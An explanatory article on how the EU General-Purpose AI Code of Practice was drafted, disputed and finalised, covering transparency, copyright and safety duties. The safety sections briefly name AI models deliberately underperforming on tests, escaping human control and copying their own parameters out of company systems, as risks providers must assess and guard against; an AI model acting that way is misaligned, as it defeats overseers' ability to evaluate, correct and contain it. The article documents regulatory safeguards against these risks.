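# The Drafting and Reception of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

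## What the AI Act required and how the drafting was organised, 2024

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that sets out how developers of general-purpose AI models can show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between autumn 2024 and summer 2025 for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. About 1,000 participants from companies, associations, universities and campaign groups could comment on three drafts. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025.

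The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, dealt with AI systems (finished products and services), and most of the Act still does. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk for these systems, which depend largely on use. For example, social scoring is illegal, while software that sorts job applicants' CVs is high-risk. General-purpose models fit badly into this scheme because their developers cannot know whether a customer will use them to sort CVs or to write birthday cards. Legislators added a separate chapter for such models after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that the chapter's criteria are independent of those for AI systems.

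### Two layers of duty

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), which opened the drafting, also gave a rough guide to size, describing models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trained on a large amount of data. Large models that generate text, images, audio or video are typical examples. The definition applies whether the developer sells access through an interface or offers the model as a free download. It excludes models that a company uses only for research and prototyping before release.

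The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. A provider can be based anywhere, so the duties also cover an American company that offers its model in the EU. A downstream provider is a company that builds a general-purpose model into its own AI system.

Article 53 applies to all providers, with a partial exception for open-source releases. The European Commission's *Article 53*, part of its online edition of the Act, gives the full wording. A provider must draw up technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, keep it current, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must also give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including with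 rights reservations, which are statements by copyright holders under Article 4(3) of the 2019 copyright directive that nobody may mine their works for text and data. It must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk, but they must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

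Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act ties this term to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models and to large-scale harm that can spread through the products built on them. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from the drafting period, gives the examples of models that lower the barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons and autonomous models that escape human control. Providers must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate the risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

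The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters would exceed the threshold after roughly 17 trillion fragments. During the drafting, the European Commission estimated that such a training run cost tens of millions of euros.

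Computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, but it is a practical one. Companies plan their computing budgets well ahead, so a provider can know before training ends that its model will pass the threshold, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing. A provider may challenge the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses none, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds an equivalent impact, considering factors such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. It can also adjust the threshold as the technology changes.

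### Why the law left the detail to a code

These articles do not give an engineer enough detail to work from. For instance, they do not specify how thorough an evaluation has to be or what a copyright policy should contain. EU product-safety law usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which are operational rules that European standardisation bodies write to support a statute. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the AI Act as product-safety legislation that relies heavily on these standards. However, no such standard existed for general-purpose models in 2024, and the duties were due to apply from 2 August 2025.

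Article 56 therefore instructed the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice, which would serve until a standard was ready. The idea seems to go back to November 2023, when the French, German and Italian governments opposed untested binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, had included codes in its own negotiating text. Negotiators added them during the closed talks that settled the law's final form.

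*Article 56*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also provides that a code should cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, including the types and sources of systemic risk and the measures for managing them, which should be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks. The European Commission made clear that the drafters could not redefine the Act's key terms, change the 10^25 threshold or decide how the AI Office would enforce the rules. Article 56 lists the level of detail of the training-content summary among a code's subjects, but the AI Office, not the drafters, wrote the template for that summary, in parallel with the Code. The template binds every provider, whether or not the provider signs the Code.

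Companies had a reason to take the exercise seriously, because the Commission could have imposed its own common rules if the drafters had not finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office had judged their text inadequate.

### What signing does legally

Signing the Code gives a provider a recognised way to show the regulator that it complies with the Act, because Article 53 lets providers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the drafters, reproduces the caveat in the Code's stated objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office can therefore still examine a signatory and find a breach. Under a separate caveat in the copyright chapter, following that chapter does not amount to complying with copyright law, which remains a matter for the courts.

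Harmonised standards have a stronger legal effect than the Code. A provider that follows one enjoys a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities presume that it complies, to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question. The Commission explicitly stated in its questions and answers that the Code carries no such presumption, though this is easy to misread because Article 53 deals with codes and standards in consecutive sentences. Legislators confirmed the Commission's position in July 2026, in Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act. The recital describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and adds that they grant no presumption of conformity.

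The 2026 amendment also clarified what counts as approval of a code. Article 53 refers to an "approved" code, but the original Article 56 contained two steps that might have counted as approval. The AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, would assess whether a code was adequate, and the Commission could then approve it through an implementing act, giving it "general validity" across the Union. In March 2025 the Commission still linked the Code's role in demonstrating compliance to that implementing act. The amendment removed the Commission's power to adopt one, and its recital states that providers should be able to rely on a code once it has passed the adequacy assessment. The Commission now makes that assessment, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

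The AI Office may also take a provider's adherence to the Code into account when it monitors compliance, and the Commission may count commitments under the Code in a provider's favour when it sets a fine. A provider may lawfully refuse to sign, but it has the same duties under the Act. It must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, which may include reporting to the AI Office, and it must do so without relying on a text that the regulator has already accepted. Article 56 also lets providers whose models pose no systemic risk limit their adherence to the Article 53 duties.

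### How the AI Office organised the drafting

The AI Office published its call for participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, and gave applicants until 25 August. Participation was unpaid, and the conditions differed by group. Model providers had to show existing or planned operations in the EU. Downstream providers and other industry organisations had to show the same, as well as a legitimate interest in the Code. Civil society groups and rightsholders' organisations had to be present in the EU and represent a wider group of affected people; the AI Office encouraged those that spoke only for themselves to work through an association. Academics and other independent experts took part as individuals and needed relevant expertise, but did not have to be based in Europe.

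A public consultation with targeted questions on the Code's subjects ran alongside the call. It drew almost 430 submissions, which were to form the basis of the first draft. On 30 September the AI Office opened the drafting with an online plenary of all eligible participants, and nearly 1,000 people attended, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

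The plenary divided into four working groups, and participants could join as many as they liked. One group handled the Article 53 duties. The other three split the Article 55 duties: identifying and assessing risks, mitigating them by technical means, and managing them inside the company. Independent experts led each group, and *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists their names and posts.

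| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (ELLIS Alicante), transparency; Alexander Peukert (Goethe University Frankfurt), copyright | Rishi Bommasani (Stanford), transparency; Céline Castets-Renard (University of Ottawa), copyright |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald (Medical University of Vienna) | Marta Ziosi (Oxford); Alexander Zacherl (independent systems designer) |
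| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal) | Daniel Privitera (KIRA Center, Berlin); Nitarshan Rajkumar (Cambridge) |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake (Stanford) | Markus Anderljung (Center for a New American Security); Anka Reuel (Stanford) |

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, was the best known of the thirteen. He chaired the group on technical mitigation and had no formal authority over the others. The call had provided for one chair to coordinate all four groups and consolidate their drafts, but the AI Office never appointed one.

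The AI Office picked the chairs and vice-chairs from experts who had volunteered through the call. It looked for expertise in a working group's subject and evidence of being able to run a large process with many competing views. Candidates had to be independent, with no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality, and had to declare any interests connected with the Code. The Office also considered geographical diversity and gender balance. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reported that three Members of the European Parliament had questioned the timing of the appointments and the chairs' international expertise before the announcement. Seven of the thirteen people appointed worked or studied at universities outside the EU, in the United States, Britain or Canada.

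The chairs were to write a first draft from the consultation responses and revise it over three rounds. In each round the working groups met online to discuss the draft, and participants could comment at the meeting or in writing within two weeks. The chairs then decided which comments to adopt. Under the call, participants were to look for common ground, and the final Code was to reflect their submissions "as far as possible". The call did not provide for a vote, however, so the chairs could adopt wording that many participants disliked. Member states followed the work through the AI Board, and the AI Office invited public bodies from around the world as observers, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

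Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs in each round, which later drew complaints of privileged access. The arrangement had some legal basis because Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite providers "to participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academia and the rest of industry "may support the process". The first workshop was held on 23 October 2024 under Chatham House rules, which let those present use what they hear without revealing who said it. The European Commission promised high-level minutes to everyone in the plenary (*First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers*, 2024).

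The whole process had to fit into about nine months. Article 56(9) set a deadline of 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began to apply. The AI Office planned to present the finished Code at a closing plenary in April, where providers could indicate whether they expected to use it. At the time of the October workshop, the Office expected to circulate the first draft in the week of 4 November.

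## The three drafts and the disputes over them, November 2024 to July 2025

The chairs presented three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. By the third draft, technology companies were complaining that the Code went beyond the AI Act's requirements. Copyright holders said it fell short of copyright law, and civil society groups said it let providers ignore discrimination.

### The first draft, 14 November 2024

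The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) appeared after about six weeks of work. The chairs described the 36-page draft as "light in detail". They wanted agreement on structure and principles before settling the specifics, so they put boxed questions throughout the text for participants to answer. These included how to decide whether a risk is systemic and who would make an appropriate outside tester.

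The draft had 22 Measures, each a general promise, and Sub-Measures that set out the specific steps. It contained no key performance indicators (KPIs), but the chairs promised to add them in later drafts as a third level, so that the AI Office could check whether a company had taken those steps.

The first draft already outlined much of what survived into the final Code. Providers of the most advanced models would write a Safety and Security Framework describing how they assess and limit systemic risks across their models, and would send the AI Office a report on each such model before releasing it. The chairs assumed that only a few companies would have such models, and warned that they might have to rewrite the text if the number grew.

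### The second draft, 19 December 2024

Participants sent 354 written submissions on the first draft, and the chairs then had three weeks to produce the second. They also met national experts and members of the European Parliament during that time, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The chairs explained in the opening statement of the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that the short interval had limited them mainly to clarifying, adding detail and "refining our approach to proportionality", which means matching the burden to the risk and the size of the company.

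The draft was nevertheless much longer, at more than 60 pages. The chairs renamed the top two levels Commitments and Measures, and added the first sample KPIs. One measured the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. Another would have given outside testers access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. The second would have been more useful because it gave testers a deadline they could hold a company to, whereas a company could meet the first by completing its paperwork, even if it chose the levels badly.

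The chairs explained many of their changes in notes beneath the text. For example, the first draft had required companies to send the AI Office the same report they used internally when deciding on a release. Some respondents objected that legal departments would then insist on approving risk research before staff could begin it. The chairs dropped the requirement and asked instead for the reasoning behind the release decision.

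### The third draft, 11 March 2025

The chairs received 336 submissions on the second draft. They said in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had concentrated on simplifying the text. They cut the Commitments for models with systemic risk from 19 to 16 and left two for all providers, one on documentation and one on copyright. A new form let companies record the required facts about a model in one place.

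The chairs removed the KPIs, writing that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and told participants not to expect KPIs in the final version. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), a legal news summary, described the change as a move from prescriptive rules to results, which gave providers more freedom in how they achieved the Code's aims. In *From bad to worse*, the picture agencies' association CEPIC called the old indicators weak but argued that without them it would be "nearly impossible to measure" whether companies kept their promises.

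CEPIC had a point, at least on copyright. The December draft would have required larger companies to document which pirate sites they excluded from crawling, and the March draft had no equivalent. Some other KPIs were kept as ordinary Measures, such as the duty to set out the copyright policy in a single document. The July text has no KPIs.

### Which risks every provider must assess

In November the chairs listed six risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic:

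- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over autonomous models
- the use of models to automate AI research
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale illegal discrimination

The December draft reduced the list of systemic risks to five by folding automated AI research into "loss of human oversight". Discrimination stayed on the list, with examples such as the widespread use of a model in high-stakes automated decisions. A second list named further risks, including privacy infringements, that signatories had to consider when looking for other systemic risks. In a note, the AI Office wrote that the lists "might ultimately be better placed" in its guidelines, because the legal term "systemic risk" applies to every provider, signatory or not.

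In March the chairs moved discrimination from the main list of risks to an appendix headed "Other types of risks for potential consideration", leaving four compulsory risks. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which the model-testing organisation METR based mainly on the March draft, covers cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

The legal argument depends on the Act's definition of a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. On a strict reading, discrimination does not fit this definition well, because a small, outdated model can also reject job applicants unfairly. An early sign of this difficulty appeared in the December draft, which traced discrimination to "model propensities" (a model's tendencies) rather than to its capabilities.

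The digital-rights group CDT rejected that reading. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that Recital 110 of the Act gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. In its comments on the first draft, CDT (2024) had asked the chairs to broaden the discrimination risk and drop the qualifier "large-scale", arguing that the evidence of bias in existing models was serious while some of the catastrophic risks on the list were theoretical.

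The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) warned that a provider could withhold information about an optional risk from downstream companies by saying it had not selected that risk. According to the copy of the letter that CDT (2025) published, outside assessments would also narrow, because assessors would examine only the risks the provider had identified. Members of the European Parliament objected too, and the letter cites a 25 March news report on legislators' "great concern".

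The protests did not restore discrimination to the compulsory list. In July, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) kept the same four risks. Discrimination appears only among the wider risks to fundamental rights that a provider must consider when it looks for further systemic risks, so a provider may consider it and conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

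### Outside testing before release

Industry's complaint that the drafts went beyond the Act was strongest on external testing. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not specify who should do it, and Recital 114 mentions internal or independent external testing, "as appropriate". The first draft, however, would have committed signatories to ensuring "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of every model with systemic risk.

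Providers told the chairs that there were still too few qualified testers, that such tests could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule could become a "de facto pre-approval regime". Other participants wanted the tests to be mandatory and stricter. The chairs sought to compromise in the second draft by requiring outside assessors for a given risk only if a company could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. A company that searched in good faith and found nobody suitable could rely on its own staff and explain why. The chairs also responded to the fear of pre-approval by stressing that companies could disagree with an assessor's recommendations.

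Readers disagreed about how the third draft changed the rule on third-party evaluations. LexisNexis reported that the draft narrowed them and allowed a grace period until November 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed the change because it made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from outside assessment, though it found the draft's safeguards "considerably diluted" since November.

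The July text, which the European Commission published, fits the Ada Lovelace Institute's reading better. Independent external evaluators must test the model unless the provider can show that it is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the Code, or the provider cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. External testing is the default again, as in the first draft, but with exemptions that the first draft lacked.

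In March, some industry bodies said that "serious issues remain" over copyright, transparency and "burdensome" outside assessments, according to *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May. The Ada Lovelace Institute doubted that the burden was heavy. It cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the systemic-risk provisions would cover only about 25 models, and argued that testing, monitoring and transparency would require a small fraction of the computing power needed to train a model.

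In a smaller dispute of the same kind, some respondents feared that the Code would create a new duty to estimate a model's training computation in advance. The chairs replied in December that companies were unlikely to start such expensive training runs without an estimate. More generally, the official description of the final Code, quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss (2025), presents it as guidance on existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens".

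### Copyright

The copyright text mainly concerns crawlers, programs that automatically collect web pages for training. A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages not to collect, and this is one way for copyright holders to reserve their rights. All four versions required signatories to use crawlers that follow these instructions, but the other duties changed repeatedly. The July column below draws on the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Copyright* (2025) and the comparison by Paul, Weiss.

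| Duty | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to content | "ensure that they have lawful access" | "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure lawful access | Do not circumvent technical barriers to access, such as paywalls | Do not circumvent technical barriers to any "unauthorised acts", which can include copying |
| Pirate sites | "reasonable measures" to exclude them, for example by using the Commission's piracy watch list | "reasonable and proportionate measures" to exclude "widely known" ones | "reasonable efforts" to exclude those that European courts or authorities recognise as such | Exclude those that European courts or authorities recognise as "persistently and repeatedly infringing" |
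| Rights reservations outside robots.txt | "best efforts" to comply | "best efforts that are proportionate to their size and capacities" | "best efforts", for protocols from cross-industry standards or widely adopted and agreed at EU level | Comply with protocols that standards bodies have adopted, or that are state of the art and widely adopted |
| Data collected by others | "reasonable copyright due diligence" before a contract | Seek assurances or check random samples | "reasonable efforts" to learn whether the collector's crawlers followed robots.txt | No such duty |

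The third draft drew the strongest reaction. A coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders said in STM's *Joint statement on the third draft* that the draft "contravenes EU law" and that they could not support it. They based their argument on the 2019 copyright directive, which allows commercial text and data mining only of works that the miner can lawfully access and whose owners have not reserved their rights. The directive does not excuse a company that made its best efforts but missed a reservation.

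Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), who drafted the copyright section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, answered this complaint in the section's recitals. The section "in no way affects" the application of EU copyright law, so a rightsholder could still sue over a reservation that a signatory had missed. This answer is legally sound but does not fully resolve the complaint, because the AI Office would judge signatories by the Code and few photographers can afford to take an AI company to court.

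In *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, the Swedish anti-piracy organisation Rättighetsalliansen argued that the draft would let companies train on any pirate site that no court or authority had yet recognised as one, and that court cases take a long time. In July the chairs kept the condition that a court or authority must have recognised the site, but they removed the words "reasonable efforts". The final text also provides for a regularly updated list of links to the official lists of such sites.

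CEPIC also complained that companies would no longer have to disclose how they honoured reservations. This overstates the change, because the December draft had required them to publish the information, and the March draft still required "reasonable measures" to let affected rightsholders obtain it. CEPIC's other objection was better founded. The December draft had asked for best efforts to prevent the kind of training that leads a model to reproduce protected works, while the March draft dealt only with models that "repeatedly" produced infringing output, which CEPIC read as tolerating single infringements. The July version calls for appropriate and proportionate safeguards against reproducing protected material, which Paul, Weiss treats as a change from the earlier "reasonable efforts".

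In *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI* (2025), COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, saw improvements for open-source developers in the third draft, although it too found that the chairs had toned down the copyright chapter's ambitions. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a legal commentary, suggested that the draft's specific ban on circumventing paywalls might improve on the vaguer duty to ensure lawful access.

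### Who was behind the changes

In June 2025 Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati argued on TechPolicy.Press that US technology companies were weakening the text. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors lobbying, had already complained that the separate workshops for model providers gave those companies privileged access to the chairs. The AI Office had promised all participants the minutes of these workshops, and in March the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and downstream companies, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

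The drafts show what changed, but seldom who asked for it. The critics' best evidence is the chairs' December note on outside testing, which records that providers in particular opposed a strict mandate and explains how the new wording addressed their concerns. But the chairs later tightened that rule. When they removed the KPIs, their opening statement did not attribute the decision to any group. CDT attributed the demotion of discrimination to a narrow interpretation of the Act. Companies may have encouraged that interpretation, but lawyers could also reach it on their own. Between March and July, the chairs strengthened the copyright rule on pirate sites and dropped the one on data collected by others, so lobbying by one side cannot easily explain both changes.

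Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) later warned more broadly, in *Regulating AI Agents*, that the discretion the Act leaves to providers, together with industry's role in setting standards, could weaken the limits on AI agents. Their argument is about how such a process tends to work and does not identify who changed a particular sentence.

Some of the pressure was public. In April 2025 the US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft Code. In early July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission to pause the Act itself for two years. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU later postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

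### Why the Code missed its deadline

The timetable began to slip long before the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. The closing plenary had already moved from April to May when the European Commission issued *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The third draft was due in the week of 17 February but came out three weeks late.

Comments on that draft closed on 30 March, less than five weeks before the deadline for the final Code. That period had to cover a last round of working groups, provider workshops, meetings with member states and new workshops for civil society. In the previous round, the chairs had taken eight weeks to produce a new draft after comments closed. They had also acknowledged in the third draft that it still lacked the clarity and coherence they expected of the final version. The Commission published the Code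 on 10 July, ten weeks after the deadline, which gave providers just over three weeks to study it before their duties began on 2 August.

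## The final text of July 2025

The final Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two have one Commitment each and cover general-purpose models in general. The third has ten Commitments and is the longest, although it covers only models with systemic risk.

### Transparency

A signatory must have its documentation ready when it places a model on the market. Zacherl's edition of the chapter includes a Model Documentation Form for this purpose, but signatories may record the required facts in another format. They must update the documentation as the model changes and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model's release.

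Labels on the form show which items downstream providers, the AI Office and national authorities may each see. Downstream providers are entitled to the items marked for them. The AI Office gets its items only on request, and must state its legal basis and purpose and ask only for what is strictly necessary. National authorities go through the AI Office, for example when checking a high-risk recruitment tool built on another company's model. All recipients must protect trade secrets. The chapter encourages but does not require companies to publish some of the documentation.

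A downstream provider can request further information that it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to meet its own legal duties. The signatory must answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act itself gives downstream companies few ways to demand detail, so a model provider could report good general performance and add a few vague caveats. The 14-day rule helps, though the two companies may still disagree about what information is necessary.

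The Act's exemption for open-source models applies to the whole chapter. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model only has to document its modification.

### Copyright

The copyright chapter commits signatories to draw up, update and apply a copyright policy. Its five Measures set out what the policy must contain.

Under Measure 1.1, the company must describe its policy in a single document and make particular people responsible for it. Publishing a summary is optional.

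Measure 1.2 bans signatories from circumventing paywalls and from crawling officially recognised pirate sites, whether they run the crawlers themselves or another firm does so on their behalf. A site counts as a pirate site only if it infringes copyright on a commercial scale.

**Rights reservations (Measure 1.3).** Crawlers must obey robots.txt and other recognised machine-readable signals, such as metadata attached to an image. Companies must publish information about their crawlers and let rightsholders sign up for automatic notice of changes. The chapter encourages, but does not require, companies that also run a search engine to ensure that a newspaper's search ranking doesn't suffer because it reserved its rights against AI training.

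**Infringing outputs (Measure 1.4).** The company must have technical safeguards against reproducing protected content. It must also forbid infringing uses in its terms or, for an open-source model, warn users against them in the documentation. These duties apply whether the company puts the model in its own product or supplies it to others.

Measure 1.5 requires signatories to give rightsholders and their collecting societies a contact point and an electronic way to complain about breaches of the chapter's commitments. Signatories must respond within "a reasonable time", with no fixed limit like the 14 days for responding to downstream providers.

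A company can take all of these measures and still infringe copyright. Signatories remain responsible for checking that their policy complies with national copyright law before they copy works in a member state, and copyright law still applies to data that third parties have scraped.

### Safety and security before release

An example makes the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* easier to follow. A hypothetical company, Corvane, is training a model that will exceed the 10^25 threshold. It notifies the Commission on 1 March and plans to release the model on 1 June.

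Corvane first needs a Framework (Commitment 1). It must confirm this document within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The four-week limit comes first, on 29 March. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The Framework describes how Corvane will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable, and who is responsible. It also gives Corvane's estimate of when it will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached.

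Next, Corvane identifies the risks (Commitment 2). It must always include the four specified ones:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model could enable attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons much easier to develop.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
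- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could help someone strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

Corvane must also look for other systemic risks, using a list of examples that includes major accidents, loss of privacy and concentration of power. It then writes scenarios for each risk it identifies. One scenario might describe a person with no laboratory training using the model to plan how to produce a pathogen.

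To analyse that risk (Commitment 3), Corvane gathers outside evidence, such as scientific literature and expert interviews, and tests the model. Its testers have to bring out the model's full abilities, using at least the skills and tools that the person in the scenario would have. They must also guard against the model deliberately performing badly. Corvane then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Under the chapter, it can express this estimate as anything from a single word such as "moderate" to a range of probabilities and a sum in euros.

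Independent external evaluators must also test the model. They need expertise in the risk and good information security, and Corvane must give them adequate time, computing power and access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. A company can skip outside testing for a "similarly safe or safer" model, or if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. If it finds nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A call and an evaluation of these lengths would take eight weeks, so Corvane would have to start looking in early April.

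Corvane compares the results with its systemic risk tiers (Commitment 4), which must be measurable levels of capability and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company must also apply a safety margin, because testers may have missed some of the model's ability, the model may improve and safeguards may fail. Suppose Corvane's second biological tier begins at 50% on a test of laboratory planning, and the model scores 44%. With a margin of ten percentage points, Corvane would treat the model as having reached the second tier, for which its Framework requires stronger safeguards.

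The company may go ahead only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model, add protections and repeat the assessment. Safety mitigations (Commitment 5) must withstand attempts to defeat them. The chapter's examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering requests and answers, and limiting early access to vetted users. Corvane might add a filter for dangerous biology questions, have its testers attack the filter, then conclude it can release the model.

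Security mitigations (Commitment 6) protect the model's parameters from theft. Corvane has to plan for outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to EUR 1 million and major attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. It must also plan for insiders and for the model copying itself out of the company's systems. The required protections include encryption, background checks and a register of every device that stores the parameters, although a company may substitute others that achieve the same objectives. A state intelligence service could spend far more than EUR 1 million, and Corvane has to defend against one only if it counts as one of the "other expected threat actors". The Commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

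### The Model Report and the duties after release

By 1 June, Corvane must give the AI Office its Model Report (Commitment 7). The report explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that conclusion would no longer hold. It contains all the relevant evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. It also outlines how Corvane intends to develop the model over the next six months.

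If the AI Office considers Corvane to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, or until around 22 June. Corvane must still send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for going ahead and any important changes in the wider risk landscape. In either case, the company does not have to wait for the AI Office's approval, as providers had earlier feared it would, and the AI Office may first see the evidence on the day of release.

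Corvane must update the report whenever it has reason to think the report's justification no longer holds, and before it releases a deliberate change that would undermine that justification. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months. Corvane can skip this update if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, if Corvane will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

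Monitoring continues after release. Corvane must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with minimal safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exemption applies. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

Corvane must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities (Commitment 9). Barring exceptional circumstances, the deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

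| Type of harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Corvane must then send further reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep the records for at least five years.

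Gardhouse and colleagues point out that harm can be hard to trace to a model when outside tools and other companies' systems also contributed. The Code partly addresses this by requiring a report even when a company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. The law itself may still have gaps. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

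Commitment 10 requires Corvane to keep detailed documentation for at least ten years after release and to be able to show the AI Office how it made its key decisions. Corvane must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 concerns the people who run this process. Measure 8.1 lists their responsibilities as overseeing the company's risk management, owning (managing) the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring that it is adequate. A company may assign these to suit its own structure. The chapter also describes one arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient. A board committee oversees the risks, and executives such as the head of research own them. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and has no responsibility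 for research or products. An internal auditor or similar person provides assurance.

Measure 8.2 requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy risk culture, shown for example by employees reporting in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

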